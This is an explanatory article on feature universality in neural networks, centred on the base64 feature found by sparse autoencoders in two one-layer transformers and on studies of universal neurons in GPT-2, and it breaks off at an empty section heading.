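# Universality of features across neural networks: the base64 feature and comparisons between models trained from different seeds

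## What is a feature, and when do two networks share one?

Feature universality is the claim that separately trained neural networks learn the same features. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as that a piece of text is in Arabic script or that a photograph contains a curved edge. The claim matters to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Understanding even one network takes a great deal of work, and researchers would have to repeat most of it for the next network if the two had no features in common. Universality also helps researchers judge whether a feature is real, because the tools they use to extract features can produce artefacts, and a feature found in two networks is less likely to be an accident of one.

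### Neurons, directions and superposition

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, so a layer of 512 neurons turns every input into a point in 512-dimensional space.

Neurons often respond to more than one property, and those that do are called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

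Researchers therefore look for features among directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. If an input contains feature 1 at strength $f_1$ and feature 2 at strength $f_2$, they assume the activation vector is roughly $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the features' directions. A feature that sits on a single neuron is the special case where the direction runs along that neuron's axis.

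Directions can also outnumber neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks make use of this. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and varied how often the features were present. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of any other whose direction overlaps with it. This matters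 little if features are rarely present together.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

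Elhage and colleagues thought of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they admit that this is slightly circular. It is fully circular when the question is universality, because any property that large networks reliably represent is then universal by definition. Defining a feature instead as a property that a given network represents as a direction leaves open whether a second network represents it too.

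### The transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. They multiply its vector by a matrix, apply a function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), multiply by a second matrix, and add the result back to the vector. A final matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In the one-layer transformers that Bricken and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 128 numbers and the MLP layer has 512 neurons.

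ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and features somewhat more likely to line up with them. No such function singles out the axes of the residual stream. Multiplying the residual stream by an invertible matrix and reversing the change in the weights that read from it would leave the model's behavior the same, as Elhage and colleagues observe about word embeddings. A given residual-stream coordinate therefore has no particular meaning, and there is no reason to compare it with the same-numbered coordinate in another model.

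### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

If features are directions, and there may be more of them than neurons, somebody has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished one. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes a strength for every entry from the activation vector $x$:

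$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

A decoder then adds up the dictionary entries in those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is feature $i$'s encoder direction, the vector that detects it. The unit vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector that writes it back. $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

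$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance penalises bad reconstructions. The sum penalises activation in proportion to its size, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries.

Shi and colleagues analyse a case small enough to work out by hand, with three features in two dimensions whose directions are 120° apart. We can take $d_1 = (1, 0)$ for text in capitals, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ for DNA sequences and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$ for Arabic script. We set the offsets to zero and let each encoder direction equal its decoder direction.

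| Features present | Activation vector $x$ | Encoder output before ReLU | Strengths $f$ | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals at 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Capitals at 2, DNA at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With one feature present, interference produces the two −1s, ReLU sets them to zero, and the recovery is exact. With two present, the encoder outputs zero for the DNA feature, even though the dictionary could express the vector exactly as $2d_1 + d_2$. With all three present at equal strength, the directions cancel, and the result is indistinguishable from an input with no features. The squared error in that row is zero even though every recovered feature value is wrong, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE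 has found the features in the input.

The sparsity penalty also distorts the measured strength. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss in the top row is 0.2. A strength of 1.95 instead of 2 lowers the loss to 0.1975, so training pushes the strength slightly below its correct value.

In a real SAE, a feature's encoder and decoder directions also differ. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions have encoder directions tilted further apart, which reduces confusion between the features. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work in a commentary published with it, measured the cosine similarity between each feature's two directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) and got a median of only 0.5. Anyone comparing a feature's direction across networks therefore has to specify whether they mean the encoder or the decoder direction.

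### What a random seed changes

The model seed is the number that sets a network's random starting weights and, often, the order of its training data. To study the seed's effects, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Changing the seed in these runs changes the starting weights and which documents end up together in a training sequence, but not the text or the architecture.

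Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy across seeds, except for two runs at 410 million parameters in which the training loss had spiked. On multiple-choice questions, Cohen's kappa, an agreement score that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5 between seeds. Two seeds therefore typically give models that are about equally accurate but disagree on a fair number of questions, so similar accuracy is not evidence of similar features.

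Some differences between networks trained from different seeds don't affect what the networks compute. If two neurons in a layer are swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, so each neuron's position within the layer is arbitrary and depends on the seed.

An SAE is also a neural network, and its seed determines its random starting weights. One can change only this seed and keep the language model the same.

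### Where the universality hypothesis comes from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) addressed this question in *Convergent Learning*, before SAEs were used to study it. They trained four image classifiers, based on AlexNet, that differed only in their random initialisation. All four scored between 58.6% and 58.9% on the ImageNet test of object recognition. They then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations on the same images correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the correlations of these pairs ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3, so some features had near-perfect counterparts while others seemed to exist in only one network.

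Li and colleagues also reported that groups of neurons in different networks spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces, even though the individual neurons did not match. They suggested that one network might use six neurons to represent human faces and another five, which would leave one of the six without a match. Because of superposition, neuron matching can also miss a feature that both networks store as a direction across many neurons.

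In 2020, Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general hypothesis, one of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The researchers had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in several kinds of vision model, but they called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such low-level features were typical or exceptional.

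### Four comparisons

"Do two networks learn the same features?" can mean quite different things in different experiments, and a result from one experiment does not carry over to the others.

Training two SAEs on the same model shows how consistently the method finds the same features, but it doesn't test universality, because only one model is involved. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the SAE seed and found that just 30% of features were shared, in a dictionary of 131,000 entries for one layer of Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recurring features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

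An experimenter can also compare models that differ only in their seed. Bricken and colleagues did this with two one-layer transformers, A and B, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) does it with nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues call such agreement "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for", since the architecture and the data are identical. Failure to find it would damage the whole hypothesis, but finding it would not rule out that features are entirely a product of the shared data and design. When the features come from SAEs, the SAEs' own inconsistency also affects the comparison. A and B each had their own SAEs, trained on activations from different tokens, so a feature of A with no match in B may be missing from model B or only from B's dictionary.

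A stricter test compares different architectures trained on the same data. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, all image classifiers of quite different design. The strictest test changes the data, and they report that some low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet. In practice, the data and the architecture often change together. For instance, a detector for base64 text appeared both in Bricken and colleagues' transformers and in earlier Anthropic models with a different activation function and somewhat different training data. Such a match is impressive, but a mismatch would have been hard to attribute to either change.

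### Three senses of "the same feature"

Suppose an SAE on model A and an SAE on model B each yield a feature for Arabic script. Calling them the same feature could mean at least three things.

Two networks may share a feature in the sense that a feature in each fires on the same inputs. To check this, researchers can run the same tokens through both models and compute the Pearson correlation between the two features' activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. This activation correlation doesn't depend on the features' directions, so it doesn't matter that the two models use different coordinates. However, different features can also be correlated. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, which would fire on many of the same photographs.

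Two features may also match in their effect on the output. In a one-layer transformer this effect is easy to approximate, because multiplying a feature's direction through the remaining matrices gives the amount by which it raises or lowers each token's logit. Bricken and colleagues correlate these amounts between models, and the result can differ greatly from the correlation of activations. Their most extreme example is a pair of features, one in A and one in B, that both fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits are negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next. They differ in small effects on thousands of other tokens, which look like interference and may serve no purpose in the models. The two features therefore probably do match, despite the negative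 correlation.

Two features may also occupy the same place relative to the other features of their models. In the three-feature example, every pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5. If a second network held the same triangle rotated by some angle, each direction would be different, but every cosine would still be −0.5. This kind of sameness concerns the arrangement of the whole set, and it does not follow from the other kinds. In the experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the most important feature responds to the same property whether the network stores four features or five. When there are four, its nearest neighbours are at right angles to it. When there are five, they form a pentagon and its nearest neighbours are 72° away. No change of coordinates that preserves angles could make these two arrangements match, even though the feature fires for the same property in both.

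## What does the base64 feature show?

Base64 is a way to write arbitrary data, such as an image or an encryption key, using only 64 text characters: the 26 uppercase letters, the 26 lowercase letters, the ten digits, + and /. Programs use it to send data through channels that accept only text, so long stretches of it appear in emails, web pages and source code. Each character represents a number from 0 to 63, which takes six bits, so four characters encode exactly three bytes.

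Base64 encodes the word `cat` as `Y2F0`. A computer stores the three letters as the bytes 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100. Base64 splits these 24 bits into groups of six, 011000, 110110, 000101 and 110100, which are the numbers 24, 54, 5 and 52. It writes 0 to 25 as capital letters, 26 to 51 as lowercase letters and 52 to 61 as digits, so the four numbers become `Y`, `2`, `F` and `0`.

A language model benefits from detecting base64 because most of what it has learned about words is useless there. The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the next token is a pair of base64 characters, and all pairs are equally likely. The best a model can do is give each pair a probability of 1 in 4,096 (64²), for a loss of 8.3. A model that doesn't recognise base64 might give a pair like `zf` a probability of one in a million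 (a made-up but plausible figure), for a loss of 13.8. Recognising base64 would lower the loss by 5.5 on every token, and base64 strings can run to thousands of tokens.

### Two transformers and their dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained their two one-layer transformers, A and B, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and changed only the seed for the starting weights. They then trained SAEs of several sizes on the 512 MLP neurons of each model. Each matched pair of SAEs had the same settings but was trained on activations from different tokens, so a quirk in one sample of text could not put the same feature in both.

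Each feature's label gives its model, SAE run and position in the dictionary. For example, A/1/2357 is entry 2357 in run 1 on model A. The dictionary has 512 entries in run 0, 4,096 in run 1 and 16,384 in run 2.

To find a counterpart for a feature of A/1, "Towards Monosemanticity" computes its activation correlation with the features of B/1 over 40,960,000 tokens and selects the feature with the highest correlation. This procedure always returns a feature, so the evidence for a match depends on how high the correlation is and whether the two features also look alike on inspection.

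### What A/1/2357 responds to

The researchers needed a definition of base64 text that did not depend on the feature itself. They built a proxy, a score that a short program can compute for any string $s$:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{base64})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the product of a probability for each character in the string, which is 1/64 if the character belongs to the base64 alphabet and $10^{-10}$ if it doesn't. The denominator is the product of the ordinary frequencies of the string's tokens. The program gives each token the highest score among the stretches of text that end there, because a feature's activation can depend on earlier text.

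The denominator is necessary because ordinary English words use base64 characters too. If `the` makes up 1% of tokens, its score is $-3\ln 64 - \ln 0.01$, or about −7.9, which is correctly low. However, the proxy is also high for hexadecimal, which writes numbers with the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F, because hexadecimal is rare and uses characters from the base64 alphabet. For example, if `9F3C` consists of two tokens that each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000, its score is $-4\ln 64 + 2\ln 100{,}000$, or about +6.4.

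Over a large sample of text, the correlation between the proxy and A/1/2357 is only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the proxy being too broad, because it also activates on hexadecimal strings, for which the model has a separate feature, A/1/3817. This is plausible, and random examples from every level of A/1/2357's activation show that the feature is quite specific to base64. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because A/1/2357 also fails to fire on single digits in base64. The researchers don't report the correlation with hexadecimal strings excluded, so it isn't clear how much of the gap those strings account for.

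The feature's effect on the output also suggests that it represents base64. For most tokens the effect is close to zero and looks like interference, but the feature clearly boosts a separate group of tokens that are highly specific to base64. The boundary between the two groups is more gradual than for features that detect scripts. A token like `fr` occurs in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French, so the model would lose accuracy elsewhere if it promoted `fr` too strongly. When Bricken and colleagues removed one of their features, the model became worse at predicting the matching text, and when they held one at a high value, the model generated such text. The SAE's training didn't use the model's output, so these effects are evidence that the model uses the feature.

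No single neuron in A closely matches the feature. The most similar neuron's activations have a correlation of 0.18 with the feature's. That neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, and it mainly promotes other tokens, such as filename endings. A researcher who compared A and B neuron by neuron, as Li and colleagues did with image classifiers, could easily have missed that both models detect base64.

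### The match in model B

The best match in B is B/1/2165, with an activation correlation of 0.85. It too is highly specific to base64, and it too promotes a separate group of base64 tokens. Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on three other features:

| Feature in A | Correlation with its proxy | Best match in B | Activation correlation with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
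| DNA sequences, A/1/2937 | 0.80 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script, A/1/416 | 0.55 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |

In every row, the feature is closer to its counterpart in the other model than to the proxy, the definition that the researchers wrote down. The gap is widest for base64, and it rules out the explanation that the two features are similar only because both roughly track the base64 alphabet. They also share most of their departures from the proxy. Their partial correlation, which is the correlation left after subtracting from each feature the part that the proxy predicts, is at least 0.82. This bound follows from the correlations of 0.85 between the features and 0.38 between A/1/2357 and the proxy, whatever B/1/2165's own correlation with the proxy is, assuming that both figures hold for the same tokens.

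Those departures aren't always mistakes. The DNA proxy accepts only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it misses `TGG AGT`, which contains a space, while the DNA feature fires on it. In all but two of the sampled cases where the feature and proxy disagreed, the text was a DNA sequence that the proxy had missed.

The researchers examined the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, most closely. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The feature is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a weight of at least 0.1 in its direction. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages and is also the closest neuron to the Hebrew feature. Superposition causes little interference here because Arabic and Hebrew seldom occur in the same passage.

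The two Arabic features' effects on token logits have a correlation of only 0.23, against 0.91 for their activations. Both features strongly boost tokens for Arabic script. As with the PLOS ONE features, the low figure comes from small, mostly unrelated effects on thousands of other tokens, which Bricken and colleagues think would ideally be zero. If they are right, A and B share what the feature does for Arabic text but have different side effects, roughly as expected if the two models packed their features into 512 neurons differently.

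It isn't obvious why the base64 match is the weakest of the four. A/1 has several base64 features but only one for DNA, so A's and B's dictionaries could have split base64 text among their features differently. But Arabic also has several features in A/1, and its match is 0.91.

### Base64 detectors in other models

Anthropic's researchers had seen a base64 detector before they found the SAE feature. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, replaced the usual activation function with a softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, so that neurons with large inputs suppress those with smaller ones. This substantially increased the share of MLP neurons that respond to a property people can describe. One neuron in a one-layer SoLU model fired on base64 text, promoting tokens that look like random mixed-case strings and suppressing common English words.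 Bricken and colleagues also recall SoLU neurons for hexadecimal and for text in capitals, and they list a counterpart of each in the smallest dictionary for A.

A neuron in one model can therefore correspond to a direction spread over many neurons in another. This extends the evidence for universality beyond models that differ only in their seed, but the comparison is less rigorous because it relies on people inspecting the neuron and the feature and describing them the same way. The researchers do not report a correlation between their activations.

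Bricken and colleagues add that the base64 feature turned up so consistently that they used it for debugging. If a new SAE lacked one, something had probably gone wrong in training. This suggests that SAEs reliably find base64 features in these small models, but it is hard to use as evidence for universality because they don't report how many runs had the feature and how many lacked it. Also, if they treat a missing base64 feature as a sign of a bug, they would probably count a real exception as a faulty run.

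There is much less evidence for larger models. The best source is Neuronpedia, a website that publishes the features of many SAEs with labels written by a language model. It lists a feature labelled "Base64 encoded strings" in layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. This feature is active on about 0.001% of tokens. In layer 31, where the SAE has a smaller dictionary, a feature is labelled "base64 and hex strings", so the two kinds of text that A/1 has separate features for may share one there. Both features come from Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* page. Layer 10 of the older Gemma 2 27B has a feature that, judging by its Neuronpedia label, fires on long hexadecimal identifiers.

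These labels are weak evidence, because Neuronpedia can show different labels for the same feature. One feature of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a label that consists only of the letters "MI" and another about Base64-encoded data. A feature of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has one label about random alphanumeric strings and another about web resources.

A feature's label can also fail to distinguish encoded text from text about encoding. The Gemma 2 feature that Neuronpedia labels "base64 encoding" promotes the tokens `Sixty`, `6`, `encoder` and `encoded`. Promoting these tokens would help a model continue a sentence about base64 after the word "base", but would be useless in the middle of an encoded string. Neuronpedia labels a feature in another SAE for Llama 3.1 8B "references to base64 encoding", which suggests the same kind of feature. Most large language models probably detect encoded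 text somewhere, but it is hard to find tests of them like those on A/1/2357, which included a proxy, an intervention and a measured match in a second model.

### How one base64 feature became three

A/1/2357 is one of three base64 features in A/1, a dictionary with 4,096 entries. Together, the three cover about the same tokens as A/0/45, the only base64 feature in model A's smallest dictionary, which has 512 entries. A/0/45 seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 16,384 entries has many more base64 features. When a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, researchers call it feature splitting.

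Of the three base64 features in A/1, A/1/2357 tends to fire on letters and A/1/2364 on digits. If the tokenizer cut `Y2F0` into single characters, A/1/2357 would fire on `Y` and `F`, and A/1/2364 on `2` and `0`. The two features promote nearly the same next tokens, but the digit feature promotes digits much less. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into one token. For example, it would cut `Bq89mp` into `Bq`, `89` and `mp`. The token after a single-digit token therefore can't begin with a digit, even in a random string.

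The third feature, A/1/1544, puzzled the researchers at first. The clue was its strong response to the token `ICAgICAg`. Three spaces in base64 are `ICAg`, so this token encodes six spaces in a row, which usually come from indented text or code. The researchers then decoded the strings on which each feature fired most strongly. Only the strings for A/1/1544 contained stretches of readable ASCII (plain English characters). This can't be luck, because a random base64 string of 20 characters decodes to 15 bytes, and the chance that all 15 are printable is $(95/256)^{15}$, or about one in three million.

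The phrase "the base64 feature" is therefore ambiguous unless one also gives the dictionary size. The two results above concern different features, though both are called base64. Bricken and colleagues list A/0/45, the broad feature, as the counterpart of the SoLU neuron, but the correlation of 0.85 is for A/1/2357, the feature for letters.

Splitting can also make two models look more different than they are. Suppose A's dictionary has one on-off feature that is active on 1,000 base64 tokens, while B's dictionary splits those tokens evenly between two such features. For rare on-off features, the activation correlation is close to the number of tokens they share, divided by the square root of the product of their two totals. The correlation between A's feature and either of B's is therefore about $500/\sqrt{1000 \times 500}$, or 0.71. With an even three-way split, it would be 0.58. Both models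 could detect base64 equally well despite these low correlations. The same formula would give 0.85 if B/1/2165 fired on 72% of the tokens that activate A/1/2357 and on no others. Real features vary in strength, so the formula is only a guide.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is some ideal set of narrow features, which an unlimited dictionary would recover and a small dictionary summarizes. On this view, A/0/45 summarizes a cluster of features that have similar directions because they promote similar tokens. They also saw features both split and merge as the dictionary grew, so the pattern is not a simple tree in which each broad feature has its own narrower descendants.

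Many features have a counterpart at every larger size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares feature directions across dictionaries of different widths. In an SAE with 512 features, 59% had a match in all the larger SAEs, compared with 73% in one with 4,096 features and 48% in one with 32,768. But features that match in direction may not fire on the same inputs. The three base64 features in A/1 have similar decoder directions, so a broad feature like A/0/45 might well have a close match in a larger dictionary even after it has split.

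### How far one example goes

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these features because they are easy to analyse. A short program can recognise Arabic script, DNA or base64 by its characters, but not text about fantasy games. Features that are easy for a researcher to define are plausibly also easy for a network to learn. If so, the four examples overstate how well typical features match across models.

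There is a further selection effect for base64. The researchers say they were especially excited about this feature because they had already seen a base64 neuron in the SoLU models, so they chose it partly because they knew it recurred. The correlation with B/1/2165 is still a new measurement, but it would have been surprising if B had no base64 feature.

Base64 is also extremely distinctive. It has no spaces, mixes capitals, small letters and digits in a way that no language does, and continues for a long time once it has started. As calculated above, failing to model it adds a large penalty on every token, so almost any competent model of internet text should learn to distinguish it from other text, whatever else the model learns. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) found that many features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mostly reflect simple statistics of the input.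 (The feature with the two conflicting labels comes from the same set.) The base64 features in A and B could be similar because they too reflect such statistics.

A base64 match between A and B is almost certain whether separately trained networks share nearly all their features or only the few that the training text makes hard to miss, so observing it gives us little reason to prefer the first hypothesis to the second. It is strong evidence against the view that features are accidents of a particular training run or a particular SAE, because on that view a correlation of 0.85 between two models with different starting weights would be very unlikely. The result is modest, but before anyone had tried, it was possible that SAEs would return a different and equally sensible-looking dictionary for every model.

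Less obvious features would make a better test. A/1/1544 is a good candidate because nobody had thought to look for a feature that separates encoded text from other base64, and the gain from having one is smaller. Bricken and colleagues name no counterpart for it in B. The pair of features for the PLOS ONE abbreviation gives a hint that less obvious features can also have counterparts. Hardly anyone would have predicted that feature, yet the pair's activations have a correlation of 0.98, higher than for base64. But the researchers picked out this example too, because the two features' effects on the logits disagreed so strikingly. Over all the features in A/1, the median correlation with the best match in B is 0.72, lower than for any of the four features in the table.

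## How similar is the typical feature in two models trained from different seeds?

Bricken and colleagues paired each of the 4,096 features in A/1 with its best match in B/1 and found a median correlation of 0.72. The same procedure on the neurons of A and B gave a median of 0.46.

A typical feature in model A therefore has a counterpart in model B, though the match is weaker than for the base64 feature. Features also match better than neurons do, but it is hard to say how much better, because each of these correlations was chosen as the highest of hundreds or thousands.

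### How activation correlation works

Let $f_t$ be the activation of a feature in A on token $t$, and $g_t$ the activation of a feature in B on the same token. Over $n$ tokens, with means $\bar f$ and $\bar g$, their activation correlation is

$$\rho(f,g)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t-\bar f)(g_t-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t-\bar f)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(g_t-\bar g)^2}}$$

Take an invented feature $f$ of A and two candidates in B, $g$ and $h$, on six tokens:

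| | `The` | `key` | `is` | `Y2` | `F0` | `.` | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ (model A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $g$ (model B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| $h$ (model B) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the means turns $f$ into (−1, −1, −1, 3, 1, −1) and $g$ into (−1, −1, −1, 2, 2, −1). The products add up to 12, and the squares add up to 14 for $f$ and 12 for $g$, so the correlation is $12/\sqrt{14 \times 12}$, or 0.93. For $h$, the products with $f$ add up to 0, so the correlation is 0 even though $f$ and $h$ both fire on `F0`, and the best match for $f$ is $g$.

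Six tokens is unrealistically few, because most real features are inactive on nearly all tokens. If these six tokens were part of a million-token text and none of the three features fired anywhere else, the means would be almost zero and the correlations would rise to 0.95 for $g$ and 0.32 for $h$. For rare features, the correlation is therefore close to the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations. Multiplying all of $g$'s activations by ten would not change its correlation, which is useful because two SAEs may scale their activations differently.

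### Logit weights and attribution

Two features that fire on the same tokens can still differ in their logit weights, the amounts by which they raise or lower each token's logit. Bricken and colleagues measured logit-weight similarity, the correlation between two features' logit weights. It was only 0.23 for the Arabic pair, whose activation correlation was 0.91, and it was negative for the PLOS ONE pair. They found that this kind of disagreement was widespread in A/1.

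Bricken and colleagues attribute the low logit-weight similarity to interference. If it instead meant that the features have different functions, the median of 0.72 would overstate how much A and B share. A made-up example shows that interference could be enough to explain the low similarity. Suppose two features both raise the same 50 tokens by 3, in a vocabulary of 50,000. Each feature also shifts every token by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated between the two models. The shared effect contributes a variance of about $9 \times 50/50{,}000 = 0.009$, and the random shifts contribute $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The correlation is then about $0.009/0.049$, or 0.18, although the two features have the same useful effect.

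Training may do little to remove these shifts. After `pone` in a citation, other parts of the model already make a word like `banana` extremely unlikely, so it hardly matters whether the PLOS ONE feature makes it slightly more or less likely.

A better test would remove each feature in turn and record how the model's prediction changes at every token, but this is expensive for thousands of features. Bricken and colleagues use a cheaper approximation, attribution similarity:

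1. At a token $t_j$, take the activation of feature $i$, written $f_i(t_j)$.
2. Look up the feature's logit weight for the token that actually comes next, $v_{i,t_{j+1}}$.
3. Multiply them to get the attribution score $f_i(t_j)\,v_{i,t_{j+1}}$, which is positive if the feature promoted the correct token.
4. Collect the scores over a random sample of tokens, do the same for the feature in the other model, and correlate the two lists.

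If the PLOS ONE feature has an activation of 5 on `pone` and a logit weight of 4 for the full stop that follows, its score there is 20. Its weight for `banana` counts only if `banana` follows `pone` somewhere, so most of the interference is excluded.

Attribution similarity agreed closely with activation correlation, and Bricken and colleagues conclude that activation correlation is a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in their one-layer models. Some agreement is expected, since activation is one of the two factors in every attribution score. But the two measures could still have disagreed. For example, if one feature promoted the full stop and the other suppressed it, their attribution scores would have had opposite signs. The conclusion is less safe for deeper models, where later layers can transform a feature's effect before it reaches the output.

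### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in larger models. They ran 100 million tokens of the Pile through replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, each trained from five seeds (a to e). For each neuron in model a, they computed its correlation with every neuron in the other four models and kept the highest value from each model.

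They compared this with a baseline in which random mixtures of a layer's neurons replace the neurons themselves. The mixtures carry essentially the same information. If they match a neuron in model a just as well as real neurons do, there is no evidence that the two models share that individual neuron. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\Big)$$

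Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron of model $m$ and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

A neuron that matched well in one of the four models usually matched well in all of them. Each neuron had a best correlation in each model, and the gap between the highest and lowest of these four values averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. A neuron's best matches also tended to be at a similar depth.

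Most universal neurons have clear interpretations. The most common kind fires on one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires on the letter itself and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to topics such as medicine or places in Canada. In later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the logits of a coherent group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.

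Gurnee and colleagues also found regularities in the weights that don't depend on matching individual neurons. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common from about the middle layer onwards, until neurons that suppress such a group outnumber them at the very end. A few neurons have more unusual roles, such as changing how confident the model is while leaving the ranking of the correct token mostly unchanged. Another effectively switches off an attention head by directing its attention to the start of the text.

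Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) got similar numbers in a replication, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which used 5 million tokens to test five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. The five models appear to come from the same training runs that Gurnee and colleagues used, so the replication does not test new seeds.

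Nandan and colleagues also report that setting universal neurons to zero changes the model's predictions much more than setting non-universal ones to zero. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that universal neurons tend to have large weights. However, Nandan and colleagues write that removing *all* the non-universal neurons had little effect, which is hard to believe because these make up about 94% of the MLP neurons. Elsewhere they describe the non-universal neurons as controls, so perhaps they removed only a sample.

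### Why features can match when neurons don't

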